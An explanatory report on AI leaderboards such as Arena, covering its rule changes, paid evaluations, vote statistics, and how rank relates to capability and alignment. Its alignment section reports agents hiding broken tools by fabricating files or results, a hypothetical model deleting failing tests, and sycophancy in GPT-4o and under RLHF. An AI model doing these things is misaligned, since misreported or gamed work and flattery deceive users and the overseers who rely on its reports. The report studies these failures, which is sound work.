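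*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models competition on preference leaderboards. Developers divide an investment between several capabilities, such as coding and writing, to win as many battles as possible. Their win rate rises smoothly with investment, whereas a reward based on rank would jump each time they moved up a place. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists if the returns on investment diminish fast enough.

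They also asked whether such competition makes all models alike. It can if the developers are good at the same things. But in one example, two developers compete on two equally important capabilities, and each is four times as productive as its rival at a different one. Each invests only in its strength, and its model wins two thirds of the battles that test that strength and a third of the others. The two models therefore tie overall but are good at quite different things.

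Raman and colleagues found a mix of both patterns in data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many providers' models. Developers improved most in the categories where they trailed their rivals, but they kept some of their particular strengths. Some of the catching up could be luck, because a category score that is too low by chance tends to rise at the next measurement. The top of the leaderboard became more crowded over time, and customers spread their use over more developers.

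This is more hopeful than the Maverick episode, but it depends on investment producing real capability. The model counts anything that wins battles as an improvement, so it treats a provider that spends its money on headings and compliments the same as one that spends it on better code.

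## What rules does Arena now follow, and what incentives does it have?

Arena has revised its rules at least three times since Singh and colleagues released *The Leaderboard Illusion* in April 2025. The paper recommended that Arena make every submitted score permanent, limit the number of private variants, retire models by the same standard whatever their licence, sample models fairly, and publish a list of removed models. Arena now publishes that list and has adopted parts of some other recommendations, but it still sets no fixed limit on private variants. In the same period, it became a company that sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks.

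### What became of the five recommendations

The table compares the policy that LMArena published on 27 May 2025 with the version that Arena dated 30 April 2026.

| Recommendation | May 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No score retraction | Public models: tests run to the end and the score appears. Private variants: only the provider gets the score, and it can withdraw the model | The same |
| A limit on private variants | None beyond the system's capacity; a "provisional" mark after more than ten parallel tests | None beyond the system's capacity; a "preliminary" mark for any released model that Arena first tested anonymously |
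| Even-handed retirement | Possible after 3,000 votes if the series has two newer models and/or more than three providers offer a better model at the same or a lower price | At Arena's discretion, with similar reasons given as examples but no thresholds |
| Fair sampling | Weight 5 for a new model until 3,000 votes, then 1; weight 3 for the top ten | Usually equal, with adjustments such as extra battles for new or leading models |
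| A public list of removals | From 15 June 2025 | Yes |

The ban on retraction covers only half of what the paper recommended, because the scores of rejected private variants stay private. One argument for keeping them private is that readers can't use an unreleased model, and providers might stop testing early versions if every failure became public. That argument doesn't apply to the number of variants, which Arena could publish without revealing any scores.

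Arena's sampling is now closer to the paper's recommendation, because it treats models equally by default and no longer gives the leaders a fixed threefold weight. Retirements are harder to predict because the thresholds are gone. An outsider who sees a model on the list of removals can't check whether Arena applied the same rule to its rivals. However, Arena doesn't list a model's licence among its reasons for retiring it, and the price comparison should help cheap open-weight models.

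Arena's current policy is undated but appears to be newer than the April text, because it covers agent mode, which Arena has since added to its rankings. Arena no longer mentions extra battles for new and leading models. It has also removed a sentence that let providers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. A provider could have used those instructions to ask for cheerful answers with plenty of headings. Customers using the same model without them would have seen a different style.

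Arena's changelog up to 26 October 2026 has no entry for either edit, so outsiders can't tell when the wording changed or whether Arena changed what it does.

### From private test to public score

Before releasing a model, a laboratory can send Arena several versions, and each one enters battles under its own codename. Arena keeps a version in battles until its score settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more, or until the laboratory withdraws it. Arena then gives the laboratory the result and removes the version.

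Arena requires every battle to include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles to be between public models only. Private variants can therefore appear in up to 80% of battles and write up to 40% of the answers. By April 2025, Arena had counted more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside more than 400 public models, according to a post in its news archive (Arena, 2026), so private testing was already a large part of the platform's work.

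To appear on the leaderboard, a model must be available worldwide through downloadable weights, a paid API with published prices, or a service such as ChatGPT. Arena now accepts only "first-party" models. In 2025 it also listed, and labeled, versions that other companies had built on or hosted. Arena removes a model if its provider doesn't keep it available for at least 30 days after release.

A provider can get a score for a model before release only if it lets Arena's users choose the model by name, publicly promises to release it within two weeks of the score, and confirms in writing that the released model will be identical. If Arena finds that the released model differs from the one it tested, it removes the model until it can test the public version.

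This rule addresses the Llama 4 Maverick episode, in which the model with the high score was not the one people could download. But Arena doesn't explain how it would detect a substitution. Anyone can compare the two versions' answers if the model is open-weight, but votes are a weak check on a proprietary model. With 3,000 votes before release and 3,000 after, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 9 points, so only a change of about 18 points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

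The minimum of 1,000 votes is also lower than the 3,000 that LMArena normally required in May 2025, although the older policy allowed a model to be listed sooner if its margin of error was small enough. The standard error after $n$ votes is roughly $347/\sqrt n$ points, so a model with 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11 points. Its 95% margin of error (1.96 standard errors) is about 22 points either way, compared with 12 points at 3,000 votes. The 22-point margin is nearly as wide as the gap between first and tenth place in late November 2026. Arena publishes the margins, and the newest leading models had closer to 3,000 votes when they appeared in IT之家's tables.

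### The preliminary mark

Arena introduced the "preliminary" mark on 18 September 2025. It means that a model was tested anonymously and that its score doesn't yet include enough new votes to reduce the effect of any luck in that testing.

The new mark applies after a single anonymous test, whereas a provider could avoid its predecessor, the "provisional" mark, by testing no more than ten variants at a time.

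However, the old policy kept the mark until a model had received 2,000 fresh votes, while the new one requires only "enough". If a model entered with 3,000 test votes and lost its mark after 1,000 fresh ones, three quarters of the initial luck would remain in its score. The mark also looks the same whether the provider tested one variant or fifty.

Arena can leave early votes out of a model's score. On 12 July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards, including code and search, using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog gives no reason, but the recalculation shows that Arena could do the same for every privately tested model.

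### What outsiders can check

In May 2025, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July, with the models' names, so that anyone could reproduce the scores. By April 2026, it was promising only "a fraction of the data collected from the platform". LMArena nevertheless says in both versions of the policy that anyone can audit the leaderboard with the public data.

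The fraction of votes that Arena releases is enough for some checks. Arena published its ranking code, Arena-Rank, in December 2025, so a statistician can read the method and run it on those votes. This would expose a mistake in the formula or a large difference between the sample's ranking and the official one, but it can't confirm a 5-point lead that depends on unreleased votes.

The leaderboard's history is probably more useful. Arena (2026) released a dataset of all its past rankings in April 2026, covering ten boards and almost three years. A researcher can use vote counts from successive rankings to estimate how often each listed model appeared in battles. They can also identify near-copies by name and easily track removals through the list of retired models.

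A researcher could use the same history to estimate how much luck private testing adds to scores. Suppose models join the board with 3,000 test votes each and scores that luck has raised by an average of 5 points. After another 3,000 votes each, their scores should have fallen by an average of 2.5 points. Chance alone moves a single score by about 4.5 points over the same period, so one model's fall would not be evidence of earlier luck, but the average across 100 models would be accurate to about half a point. The researcher would need to know which models had carried the preliminary mark and compare them with models that were never privately tested, because new competitors and new kinds of prompt also move scores.

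Arena's own data still doesn't show how many private variants were behind a released model or how the rejected variants scored. Outsiders can count codenames by collecting battles themselves, as Singh and colleagues did, but a codename doesn't identify the provider.

Arena's filters are hard to check too. In July 2025 it reported that removing repeated prompts discarded about 10% of all votes, and that just under 4% of votes came from chats that tried to expose a model's identity. Since September 2025 it has also excluded users with statistically unusual voting patterns, one of several defences against false votes. These filters are sensible, but a small imbalance in what they remove can change a score. If a model has 5,000 wins and 5,000 losses, and a filter removes 450 of the wins and 550 of the losses, the model's win rate rises to 50.6%, which is worth about 4 points. There is no evidence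 that Arena's filters favour anyone, but a researcher who has only the filtered votes could not tell if they did.

### SEAL Showdown's stricter rules

Scale AI's rival board shows that some of the paper's recommendations are practical. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) commits Scale AI to keeping every listed model's score up for at least 30 days and to giving 30 days' notice of a removal, with a countdown on the board. The company can remove a model only if the public can no longer use it or the same provider has a newer version in the same category. Arena, by contrast, can remove a model because a competitor has a better or cheaper one.

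As far as its design permits, Scale chooses pairs of models with the active-sampling rule that Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to use. One of the two models is always the one the user was already talking to, so Scale lists the pairs that most need votes and waits for a user whose current model is on the list. Voters must verify their identity and can hold only one account, which makes large-scale vote rigging more expensive.

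Arena and Scale differ most in the data they release. Scale gives outsiders none of the votes behind its ranking, and it holds back similar data for 60 days after collecting it. This makes it harder for a provider to train on voters' current preferences, but it also prevents anyone outside Scale from recalculating the ranking, even approximately. Arena releases part of its data, which lets outsiders approximate its ranking but makes it easier for providers to train on what voters like.

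Scale lists only public models, but its published rules don't mention private tests. Scale also has a conflict of interest, because Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025. If this influenced the first ranking, it didn't help Meta much, since Llama 4 Maverick tied for second to last among 13 models, within a few points of the bottom.

### Who pays Arena

Arena's board is free to use, and Arena had no paid product for its first two years. On 16 September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that analyses how a customer's models do with Arena's users. Felicis, the venture capital firm that co-led Arena's January 2026 funding round, describes the leading model developers, which are also the companies at the top of the board, as customers.

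By January, the service's annualised revenue, which scales up a short period's sales to a full year, had passed $30 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It had reached $100 million by June, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). In October investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The two lead investors, Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, have also invested in companies whose models Arena ranks, Anthropic and OpenAI respectively.

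Arena's customers pay for what they use, and its chief executive has acknowledged that this income does not recur as subscription income would. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, infers from Arena's rapid growth that a few large laboratories and enterprises provided most of its early revenue. If so, one dissatisfied laboratory could noticeably reduce Arena's income by running fewer tests.

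The conflict-of-interest argument rests mainly on Arena's discretion over routine decisions, and it doesn't depend on anyone at Arena altering a score. Arena decides how many variants fit within its capacity, when a model has enough fresh votes, which models get extra battles and when to retire one. A company could favour its best customers in all of these decisions, and each would still look like routine management. Credit-rating agencies face the same problem because bond issuers pay for the ratings.

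Arena's incentive is clearest in the limit on private variants. Sacra describes Arena's revenue as growing with the number of evaluation campaigns and votes a customer uses. Arena's policy doesn't say whether anonymous tests of unreleased models are part of the paid service. If they are, a strict limit would cost Arena money as well as annoy its customers.

Arena's business also involves sharing vote data. SiliconANGLE reported that customers of AI Evaluations get samples of the underlying feedback to verify the results. Under the May 2025 policy, a provider could receive up to 20% of the votes from a private test. Later versions still allow Arena to share conversations from such tests but give no percentage.

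Arena has shown that training on its votes can help a model climb a leaderboard. In October 2026 its researchers trained FLUX.2-dev, an open-weight image generator, on 5 million Arena votes together with a set of explicit quality criteria. The resulting model reached second place on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard. Arena now collects the votes, trains models on them and ranks those models.

### Arena's answer

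Arena has mainly replied by promising neutrality. When it took its first outside investment in May 2025, LMArena pledged to "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space". In *$100M in eight months*, Arena thanks users for helping sustain "a free and independent platform" and describes its work with laboratories as transparent and open. When it announced the October funding, Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and said it was taking on this role.

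Arena also has a commercial reason to keep that promise. Laboratories pay for its results because other people trust them, and a proven case of favouritism could wipe out most of the company's $3.1 billion value. Its customers are rivals who watch the leaderboard closely, so OpenAI would have good reason to complain if Google's models got special treatment.

That pressure works best against favouring one large laboratory over another. It does much less to stop rules that suit all the large laboratories. One such rule allows unlimited private testing, which every big customer can use and which mostly disadvantages small companies and universities that buy little from Arena. The leaderboard policy also has no rule about paying customers, such as one separating the staff who sell evaluations from those who run the ranking.

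There appears to be no published independent audit of Arena's current rules or its paid service, AI Evaluations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* comes closest, but its data end in April 2025, five months before the service began, and its lead authors worked for a company with models on the leaderboard. Arena has funded outside research on evaluation since February 2026, but researchers with Arena grants would have a conflict of interest in auditing it.

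An auditor with access to the private records could compare paying and non-paying providers on the number of variants tested, the sampling rate and how long each model kept its preliminary mark. This would not require publishing codenames or rejected scores. Arena could make a smaller change without an auditor by printing the number of variants tested next to each new model's score. A reader who saw "27 variants tested, 3,000 votes each" could calculate that luck had added at most about 13 points, on average, to the score at release.

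## Does a high rank show that a model is more capable?

Even if Arena ran its leaderboard flawlessly, a score would still only summarize users' votes. Users write a prompt and vote for the answer they prefer, usually after a quick read. How much their votes show about capability depends on whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one. They can judge a limerick or a politer version of an email by reading it, but they often can't judge an answer about a drug interaction or a legal precedent, because people who already know the answer have less reason to ask. Code and arithmetic fall in between, since users can check them with some work.

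A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that model A answers a share $d$ more of the prompts correctly than model B does. When only one of the two answers is correct, voters choose it with probability $a$. In all other battles they are equally likely to choose either. Then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\tfrac12+d\left(a-\tfrac12\right),$$

and near an even contest A leads by about $695\,d\,(a-\tfrac12)$ Arena points. If A is right on 90% of prompts and B on 80%, $d$ is 0.1.

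| How often voters pick the only correct answer | A's win rate | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | 35 points |
| 70% | 52% | 14 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 49% | −7 points |

B makes twice as many mistakes as A, yet the gap between them would be only 35 points if voters were always right, and 14 points if voters were right 70% of the time. The result in the last row could occur if the wrong answers were longer or sounded more confident.

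### Do voters pick the correct answer?

Surge AI argues that Arena's voters belong near the bottom of this table. It reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. One winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The voter could have checked this by calculating the areas, which are about 64 square inches for the round pan and 117 for the rectangular one. Another winning answer put a line of Dorothy's from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

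Surge sells evaluations and human feedback to AI developers, so it competes with Arena for customers. Surge doesn't explain how it picked the 500 votes it reviewed, who judged them, whether the judges already knew which answer had won, or how often they agreed with one another. It also doesn't separate questions of fact from questions of taste. Surge says voters skim for two seconds before they click but gives no timing data.

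The meaning of the 52% disagreement rate depends on whether the judges could choose a tie, which isn't reported. If they had to pick one of the two answers, they would have disagreed with a coin toss about as often. But Arena's voters can choose a tie, and two people who picked at random between A, B and "tie" would disagree 67% of the time. The two examples are real failures, but we can't tell from the overall figure how common such failures are.

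In 2024, Arena's founders, Chiang and colleagues, asked experts to judge a sample of battles again, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up facts where necessary. Users agreed with the experts 72% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. However, these battles set GPT-4 Turbo against two much weaker models, Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5, so the better answer was probably easier to spot than in a battle between today's leading models. The online workers in Wu and Aji's experiment did worse, rating long answers with major errors above short correct ones, but unlike Arena's users, they were judging answers to other people's questions.

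Arena could measure $a$ for its current voters. It could take prompts with a single checkable answer, such as arithmetic problems, find the battles in which exactly one model answered correctly, and count how often that model won.

### The text board and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, allows a comparison that doesn't depend on Arena's voters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Eight models in IT之家's early September 2026 table of the text leaderboard also have scores in Epoch AI's data from 1 September.

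| Model | Arena text score | Order on Arena | Epoch index | Order on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1507 | 1 | 162.5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1505 | 2 | 155.0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1502 | 3 | 155.9 | 5 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | 1499 | 4 | 155.2 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 (High) | 1493 | 5 | 161.6 | 2 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 1492 | 6 | 154.3 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 (Max) | 1489 | 7 | 157.3 | 3 |
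| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1480 | 8 | 156.4 | 4 |

Fable 5 leads both lists, but the other seven models are in very different orders. If $D$ is the difference between a model's two places, the rank correlation is

$$1-\frac{6\sum D^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 78}{8\times 63}=0.07,$$

where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

Arena scores may still be related to capability. With eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the true value could be anything from clearly negative to fairly high. All eight are also near the top of the board, where the differences between models are small compared with the errors in both measures. The entries don't match exactly either, because Epoch AI gives each model one score across its effort settings, while Arena lists some settings separately. Using Arena's ordinary entries for Opus 4.6 and 4.7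 instead of the "High" ones still gives a correlation of 0.07.

One of the disagreements is too large to be noise. Opus 5 scored 12 points below Opus 4.6 on Arena, give or take about 6, so voters slightly preferred the older model. On Epoch's index, Opus 5 is 6.6 points ahead, and the two models' 90% intervals are more than two points apart. Opus 4.8 also scores higher on the index, at 157.7, than 4.6 and 4.7, but in mid-November it ranked 27th on Arena's text board with 1482 points, about 20 below them. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, Anthropic's models got better at benchmarks, but Arena's voters did not like them any better.

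The two measures agree much better when models are far apart in ability. Arena gave OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b a score of 1317, so Fable 5, at 1506, would beat it in about 75% of battles. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-20b is 26 points behind Fable 5. Vicuna 13B, now 393rd on Arena, scores 94 on the index. The correlation of 0.72 that Zilinskas and colleagues found on the French leaderboard also suggests broad agreement.

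### Why large differences look small

Fable 5 was only 2 points ahead of Opus 4.6 on Arena in September, but 7.5 points ahead on Epoch's index, which is more than six months of progress at the recent rate. gpt-oss-20b trails Opus 4.6 by 18 points on the index and 188 on Arena, or about ten Arena points per index point. By a rough estimate from that ratio, Fable 5 should have led Opus 4.6 by about 77 points and won 61% of their battles. The index score for gpt-oss-20b is uncertain, but even a score at the bottom of its interval would imply a lead of about 50 points.

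The contrast was sharper by the week of 16 to 22 November, when IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5.2 (Max), Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) and Claude Opus 4.6 (High) at 1503 points each. By then, Fable 5.2 was one of the two top models on Epoch's index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The top score on that index was 166 in September, so Fable 5.2 is probably at least 11 points above Opus 4.6 on it.

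Easy prompts probably explain much of this. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that for most purposes Fable 5.2 "will not be appreciably better" than Claude Opus 5.5, and recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Most text battles end after one exchange. If one prompt in twenty is hard enough to separate two models, and the stronger model wins 90% of those battles and half of the rest, it wins 52% overall, which gives it a lead of only 14 points.

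A compressed score can accurately reflect everyday use. A company whose staff mainly want help with emails may gain little from the stronger model. A company that wants an AI system to work on its own for hours needs evidence from prompts that require such work, and the average of all text battles includes little such evidence.

Voters' mistakes shrink the gaps between scores further. If voters pick the correct answer 70% of the time when only one is correct, then by the formula above, the September gap of 2 points, with its margin of about ±6, is consistent with Fable 5 answering up to 6 percentage points more of the prompts correctly. If they pick it only 55% of the time, the difference could be up to 24 percentage points. A near-tie on the board is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally accurate.

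### Coding boards

Arena ranks models on code in two main ways. One uses the coding prompts from ordinary text chat, where users read the code and may or may not run it. The other, the front-end board, ranks models on the web pages they build, which users can see and try.

The front-end board separates models much more than the ranking on coding prompts does. In early September, its top ten covered 172 points, while the top ten on coding prompts were within 19 points of one another and the top three within a single point. Fable 5 was 3 points ahead of Fable 5.1 (Max) on the text board but 133 points behind it on the front-end board, a gap at which Fable 5.1's pages would beat Fable 5's about 68% of the time. Opus 5 ranked third at "Max" and seventh at "High" on the front-end board, with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 outside the top ten. This matches Epoch's index, which places Opus 5 highest of the three.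 On coding prompts, however, Opus 4.7 (High) was first, Opus 4.8 (High) eighth and Opus 5 outside the top ten.

A wider spread doesn't guarantee a more accurate order, though. Five models were on both September boards and have index scores, if we take Fable 5.1's score of 164 from a slightly later edition of the index. Their order on the text board had a correlation of 0.9 with the index. On the front-end board it was only 0.4, because Fable 5, the second best of the five on the index, came last. Five models are far too few to show which board tracks capability better, but they do show that the 0.07 correlation for the text board depends heavily on which models are compared.

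Building a good-looking web page is also only one part of programming. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the overall index with 166 and set a record of 170 on its mathematics version, but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1 with 167. Arena's front-end voters preferred GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.1, by 35 points in early September and by 22 (about ±12) in mid-November. Both results can be right, because a visitor can judge a page's layout and buttons in a minute, while faults in the underlying code may take a developer weeks to discover.

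### Expert and agent boards

Arena also has an Expert board for specialist prompts. Specialists should be better at spotting wrong answers, so this board could be a better guide to capability than the general one. Apparently no one has published a test of whether its voters choose correct answers more often than voters on the general board. The Expert board is also noisier, since it averaged fewer than 30 votes per pair of models when Hays and colleagues studied it in January 2026. With that few votes, the win rate for a pair has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

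The agent board, which opened in June 2026, relies less on users' verdicts. It covers sessions in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, and Arena scores what happens during the work, such as whether users download the files, complain or ask for another attempt. A user who downloads a finished spreadsheet probably found it useful, but the figures could still be wrong.

The table compares three boards in the week of 16 to 22 November, except for Carbon's agent figure, which is from the week before. IT之家 describes the agent percentage as "net improvement".

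| Model | Text | Front-end | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 (1st) | 1769 (4th) | 16.9% (3rd) |
| Gemini 4 Neon (High) | 1513 (3rd) | 1765 (6th) | 18.3% (3rd) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 (5th, High) | 1819 (2nd, Max) | 19.1% (2nd, Max) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 (7th, Max) | 1824 (1st, xHigh) | 27.4% (1st, Max) |

Fable 5.2 at the same "Max" setting was seventh on the text board and first on the agent board, where it led Opus 5.5 by more than eight percentage points. That lead was down from 11 points a week earlier but still well outside the margins of error. On the front-end board, the gap between the two models shrank from 23 points to 5, and a 5-point gap could easily be chance.

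Arena is still changing how it calculates the agent scores. Until 30 September, its measure of steerability counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user had corrected it. A model therefore had more chances to earn credit if it made more mistakes, and earned nothing if it made none. Arena now scores every turn it can judge. On 12 October it corrected a similar flaw in its measure of how models use the command line. That measure had ignored sessions without errors, and its simple rules sometimes counted a correct test or an empty search as a failure. Another AI model now decides what counts as an error. Arena said that many models' scores had shifted, so a change in rank around those dates does not necessarily mean that a model had improved.

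### Tests of professional work

Leaderboard rank can also be compared with results on professional tasks. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a tax test in which a model has to examine a client's records and find problems the client may have missed. To pass, it must meet at least 95% of the marking criteria. Fable 5.1 (Max) passed 9.6% of its attempts and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (High) passed 3.2%. At the same settings on Arena's text board in late November, Argon led Fable by 17 points and would be expected to win 52% of their battles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the tax test with 10.8% and was third on Arena's front-end board, but it was outside the text board's top ten. Tax is a narrow field, and Surge is again testing models for a market in which it competes with Arena. Still, the comparison shows that a model can be slightly more popular in chat and pass far fewer tests of careful work.

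Models rank in a different order on other tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though it did badly on software engineering, and the article called Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement but "still overrated". Arena's agent board ranked the two in the opposite order, with Neon third and GPT-6.2 Astra seventh. The two measures cover different work, so this disagreement alone does not show that either is wrong about capability.

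### What votes measure well

Arena largely avoids the problem of test questions leaking into training data, because most of its prompts are new each month and have no answer key to memorise. By the earlier estimate, even a provider that had seen all the repeated prompts could gain only about 13 points from them.

Arena's prompts also come from people who want an answer. They misspell words, leave out information, change their minds and ask about things that no test designer would think of. Handling this well is a useful skill that a test made of tidy exam questions may not measure.

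Preference is also the right thing to measure for many tasks that have no correct answer, such as writing a wedding speech. Epoch's index includes little about this kind of quality, so a model with a high index score and a mediocre Arena score may be very good at hard problems but tiresome to talk to. A difference like this might explain the slight preference for Opus 4.6 over Opus 5, though we can't tell from the scores alone what voters liked.

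### Which comparisons a rank supports

Large gaps within one category are the most informative. A lead of 100 points means users would prefer the higher-scoring model's answers about 64% of the time. Between models with thousands of votes each, chance can't explain a gap of that size, and a modest difference in style probably can't explain all of it. So the higher-scoring model is probably better at that kind of task, particularly if users can judge the quality of the result. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick is a reason for caution, because Meta had tuned it for conversation.

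A gap of 10 or 15 points is much weaker evidence of a difference in capability. In late November, Gemini 4 Carbon was 14 points above Gemini 4 Neon on the text board, with a margin of about ±13. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models on its own set of benchmarks, found Neon slightly more capable than Carbon. Such a reversal is unsurprising, and a buyer choosing between the two would learn more from trying both on a few dozen real tasks.

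Scores from different boards can't be compared. Fable 5.2 scored 1824 on the front-end board and 1503 on the text board, but this doesn't mean that it is better at building web pages than at conversation.

A rank also can't show whether a model is good enough for a job, because it only compares the model with the other entries on the leaderboard. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

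Finally, a rank applies only to the setting at which the model was tested, which may not be the one a company uses. On the front-end board in early September, Opus 5 ranked third at "Max", with a score of 1688, and seventh at the cheaper "High" setting, with 1661.

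## Does a high rank show that a model is well aligned?

Here, a model is aligned if it acts as its users and developers legitimately intend, which includes telling the truth about its own work and leaving alone what nobody asked it to change. People can also like a model that isn't aligned. Someone who asks a model to repair a program that fails its tests will at first be pleased to hear that every test now passes, even if the model deleted the tests.

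Alignment also differs from capability, and a vote on Arena measures neither directly. *Investigating models for misalignment*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that capability tests measure what a model can do, while alignment tests have to establish whether it will misbehave given the opportunity.

### What a voter can see in an answer

Voters can easily spot rudeness, a needless refusal or a missed instruction, and their votes lower the scores of models with these faults. They are much less likely to notice a confident falsehood on a subject they don't know. Flattery is pleasant to read, so voters may notice it and vote for it anyway. Third parties harmed by an answer, such as the target of a dishonest review, don't get to vote on it.

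Shortcuts are even harder to see, because they happen before the answer appears. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes 200 tasks with a fault in the working environment, such as a broken tool. The 11 models tested typically hid the problem by guessing results, using a different source from the one requested or making up a file. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this kind of outcome a "corrupt success" and disqualify it in their scoring, because a test that checks only whether the task was completed would count it as a pass. A voter who sees only the finished work could make the same mistake.

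Voting can also lower the rank of a model that behaves well. A user who asks for a convincing fake bank email will prefer the model that writes it. Such requests are probably too rare to affect the ranking much, though. 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, reported that for a safety test in December 2026, Arena took 180,000 real conversations and picked out 735 requests that a model should refuse. That is 0.4%, although Arena may have missed some harmful requests. If 0.4% of battles involved such requests, a model that always complied would beat an otherwise equal model that always refused in 50.2% of battles, a lead of 1.4 points. The text ranking therefore shows very little about how a model handles dangerous requests.

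### How approval can reward flattery

ChatGPT is the best-known case of training on approval leading to flattery, though the approval signals were not Arena votes. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* recounts users' complaints that OpenAI's models had become overly deferential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

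OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

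The episode shows that a model can please the people trying it and still behave in a way its developer considers a failure. It doesn't show how much flattery helps a model on Arena, because Arena users choose between two anonymous answers rather than giving a thumbs-up to a single one.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them, and their views became more extreme and more certain after talking to the agreeable ones. They also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased. A leaderboard voter with the same impression could reward flattery without realizing it.

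*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines AI advice about personal conflicts. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with more than 2,400 participants, people who received sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again, and the other people in the conflicts did not rate the advice.

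Flattery can help only when a user has a belief or a decision to defend, and many Arena prompts involve neither. If one prompt in ten involves either, and the more flattering answer wins 60% of those battles and half of the others, the flattering model wins 51% overall and leads by 7 points, enough to matter near the top of the text board. The one-in-ten and 60% figures are guesses. Seeing a flattering answer beside a blunt one might also put some voters off, which the two studies did not test.

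Training can amplify a weak taste for flattery, as it can for lists. The usual method balances a high reward score against staying close to the model's original behaviour. If answers that agree with the user score $g$ higher than answers that correct them, and nothing else differs, the best solution multiplies the odds of agreeing by

$$e^{g/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose raters prefer agreement 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry gap is then $\ln(55/45)$, or 0.2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, the odds of agreeing rise about 7.4 times, so a model that agreed in 30% of such cases would end up agreeing in 76%.

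Real answers differ in many other ways, but Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) found a related result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. To a first approximation, training makes a model more sycophantic if the reward model scores answers that agree with the user higher, on average, than answers that correct the user. A developer can counteract this by explicitly penalizing agreement, but a provider that wants votes has less reason to.

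### When the judge is an AI

Some developers use AI judges as a cheap substitute for human voters. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (ICLR 2025), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether the judges' preferences matched more concrete measures of alignment. They combined 19 benchmarks covering safety, world knowledge and instruction following, and found that the judges' preferences did not correlate with results in any of the three areas. The judges gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy or safety.

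This is weaker evidence about people, because AI judges have biases of their own. In September 2026, Arena reported that they prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. The experiments by Feuer and colleagues also relied heavily on small open models that differed mainly in their final training. When models are that similar in ability, even a useful measure may correlate poorly with another.

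But the result may not be limited to AI judges. Their rankings on ArenaHard closely match Arena's human ranking, and Wu and Aji's online workers also let length outweigh major errors. We don't yet know whether human votes are as uninformative about safety as AI judgments, but the result is a good reason to measure safety separately, whether people or AI models do the judging.

### Arena's Alignment Index

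On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which ranks models by misconduct instead of preference. It compared 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. Arena lists unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion among the failures the index covers.

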